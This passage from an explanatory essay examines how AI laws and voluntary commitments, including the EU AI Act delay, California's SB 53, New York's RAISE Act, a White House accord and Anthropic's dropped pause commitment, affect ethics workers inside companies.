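This is a journalist's assessment, and no published study appears to have measured budgets or jobs before and after the proposal. The effect is plausible, though, because product teams seldom plan more than three months ahead. An ethics worker who asked in October 2025 for staff to document a hiring tool could point to a deadline ten months away, already a long time for such a team. Two months later, a product manager could reasonably answer that the deadline was about to move. Colleagues may also take the new date less seriously than the old one, since they have seen the EU postpone it once.

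The best evidence on readiness in those months is a small survey in *From Obligation to Specification*, which closed on 11 March 2026, when the high-risk duties were officially less than five months away. Of the 15 respondents, six said their organisation was trying out measures or adapting its processes, four said it was only monitoring developments, and one said it had requirements fully in place. None of the 15 used automated checks.

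The five respondents who worked in high-risk settings rated the Act as more important than the others did, but scored 40 out of 100 on the researchers' readiness index, compared with 60 for the others. With so few people, one or two answers could produce that gap. It may also be that the high-risk respondents had more to do to comply, and so were further from ready. The researchers recruited through their own networks and specialist mailing lists, so readiness in ordinary companies is probably lower still.

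The survey can't show whether the proposed delay slowed anyone down, because nobody asked the same people before November 2025. One respondent said the main difficulty was finding the capacity to meet the Act's obligations alongside daily delivery pressure. That problem would exist under a firm deadline too, although the deadline would make it easier to ask for more staff.

### Does the rule cover the product?

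Even a law that arrives on time is no use to an ethics worker whose product falls outside it. The AI Act's high-risk duties cover a list of uses, and some respondents in the readiness survey expected their projects to stay out of scope. The new American state laws on AI cover far less, because they apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It chiefly covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee of a covered company who finds that its hiring tool ranks women too low can't cite SB 53, because that harm doesn't meet the definition. The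 law could make that employee's job harder if the company moves staff from fairness to catastrophic risk.

For work the law does cover, the duties are mostly writing and reporting. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. The fine is at most $1 million per violation.

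New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

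A company meets a duty to publish a policy by releasing a document that includes everything the law demands. Meta's settlement over housing ads instead created a duty to achieve a result. It set a target for who sees an ad, and Meta would breach it by missing that target, however good its documents were. None of the three state laws sets a comparable target for how safe a model must be.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework as well as publish it, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't. The company chooses the standard that the state enforces. An employee who sees a team skip a test that the framework promises can argue that skipping it breaks the law, not just company policy.

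The same rule also encourages developers to make vague commitments. A developer is easier to fine if it promises ten specific tests than if it promises "appropriate evaluation", and the lawyers who review its framework will notice this. Waldman and Edelman worried that companies would decide for themselves what vague laws mean, and here the legislature has asked them to do so.

### Will anyone enforce it?

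Interviewees told McCormack and colleagues that companies often treat fines as an acceptable risk and tend to do the legal minimum. Some thought that an order to stop an activity would work better because it would hurt profits more. This fits the laboratory evidence that weak penalties can backfire.

By that measure the state fines look weak. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest company that the main duties cover. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of its high-risk duties. A product manager who compares $1 million with the value of launching a new model a month early will probably launch early.

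However, a breach can harm a company in ways beyond the fine. Asked what worried them about breaking the rules, 12 of the 15 respondents to the readiness survey chose legal and liability risks, ten chose damage to reputation and eight chose the loss of contracts or other business. A state could do an AI developer serious commercial harm by publicly accusing it of ignoring its own safety framework, even if the fine were small. But an official would first have to learn of the breach and decide to act, and SB 53 is too new to have much of an enforcement record.

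Outside auditors could find breaches that officials would miss, but interviews by McCormack and colleagues give reasons to check who pays the auditors. Participants said employees' bonuses often depended on passing certification, which rewarded them for presenting their systems favourably. Some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, so the company could respond first. Two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients.

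These complaints concerned existing certificates, such as one for information security. The same conflict would arise if an AI developer chose and paid its own auditor. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the state accepts as independence, and on whether an auditor examines the company's conduct or only its files.

### When companies only promise

A company can adopt voluntary rules immediately, without waiting for a law. It is also easier to agree on rules that aren't binding. Evers (2024), in *Talking Past Each Other?*, compared what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. Until the Commission turned to binding law, all three appeared to agree. They named nearly the same principles and mostly described unfairness as a technical fault that engineers could fix.

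The Commission's 2020 white paper and its 2021 proposal for the AI Act ended this agreement. The proposal would have given regulators full access to the data that companies use to train and test high-risk systems, and in some cases to source code. Google and Microsoft, which had both spoken in favour of transparency, objected, citing security, privacy and trade secrets. They also opposed a requirement that data sets be "free of errors and complete", which Google said was not technically feasible.

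Evers concludes that the prospect of binding law made the companies reveal preferences that the talk of ethics had hidden. That seems right about transparency, where the companies had never had to say what they would refuse to disclose. The conclusion is less clearly right about data quality. No large data set is free of errors, and the final Act requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible", so the companies' objection was at least partly sound. Microsoft also proposed its own standard, that high-risk systems should serve different demographic groups about equally well. Evers reads the preference for such targets as a way to keep control over how companies meet them, but a regulator could find such a target easier to test than a rule about data.

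The Commission's position changed too. Its ethics guidelines had counted human prejudice and unfair market practices among the sources of bias, while the proposal dealt mainly with bias in data. Evers relies on one person's reading of public documents from two companies, and does not claim to prove that the proposal caused the change. Still, something similar probably happens inside companies. A product manager can sincerely agree that transparency matters and realize they have reservations only when someone asks for the training data.

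Governments also run voluntary schemes. The European Commission's AI Pact invites companies to meet the AI Act's key obligations early. In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) reports that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition.

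Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors would apply are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

The accord creates no fine, but it has a near deadline, names only six companies and has the president's attention. Inside those companies, a White House deadline at the end of the year may win staff and money faster than a binding European duty that starts in December 2027. The accord could also lose its influence quickly if the administration loses interest. Breaking a promise can have legal consequences in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public statement as deception. Its 2011 case against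 Google rested partly on a claim that the company had broken its own privacy promises. However, nobody is required to bring such a case under a voluntary scheme.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 that committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their abilities. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

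The company justified its decision by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that no single company could meet the strictest safety requirements alone. Expecting a law therefore seems to matter to executives as well as to product teams. A company can accept a costly rule more easily if it expects the rule to bind its rivals soon.

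Critics reply that the commitment would only matter when it was hard to keep. Outsiders can't rely on a promise that a company can drop because its rivals won't make the same one. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably don't all object to the same thing.

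The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if one leading developer stopped training. The commitment was worth making if rivals would have felt pressure to follow or governments would have taken the pause as a warning, but not if rivals would simply have taken the developer's customers. Nobody can settle this from experience, because Anthropic never stopped training under the original rule.

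Less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and no rule required it. Executives who drop a rule may still act on the concern behind it, but they then decide when to pause and for how long. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

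### Law or values?

A rule that a company writes for itself works much like law for an engineer if a reviewer can block a release, because the engineer can't change the rule and may not care who wrote it. The compulsory responsible AI review in Ahlawat and colleagues' study seems to have had this effect. If nobody checks, the rule is closer to a published code of ethics, and in trials, simply reading such a code had no measurable effect on people's decisions.

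For executives, a self-imposed rule works more like a value, since they can rewrite it when it becomes too costly. An ethics worker can stop a product manager by saying "Our policy forbids this," but the final decision belongs to an executive who may want the launch just as much, rather than to someone outside the company, as it would under a law.

SB 53 falls between a voluntary commitment and a fixed legal requirement. A large developer in California can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Until it makes the change, the law requires it to follow the existing framework, so staff can cite the framework as a legal obligation.
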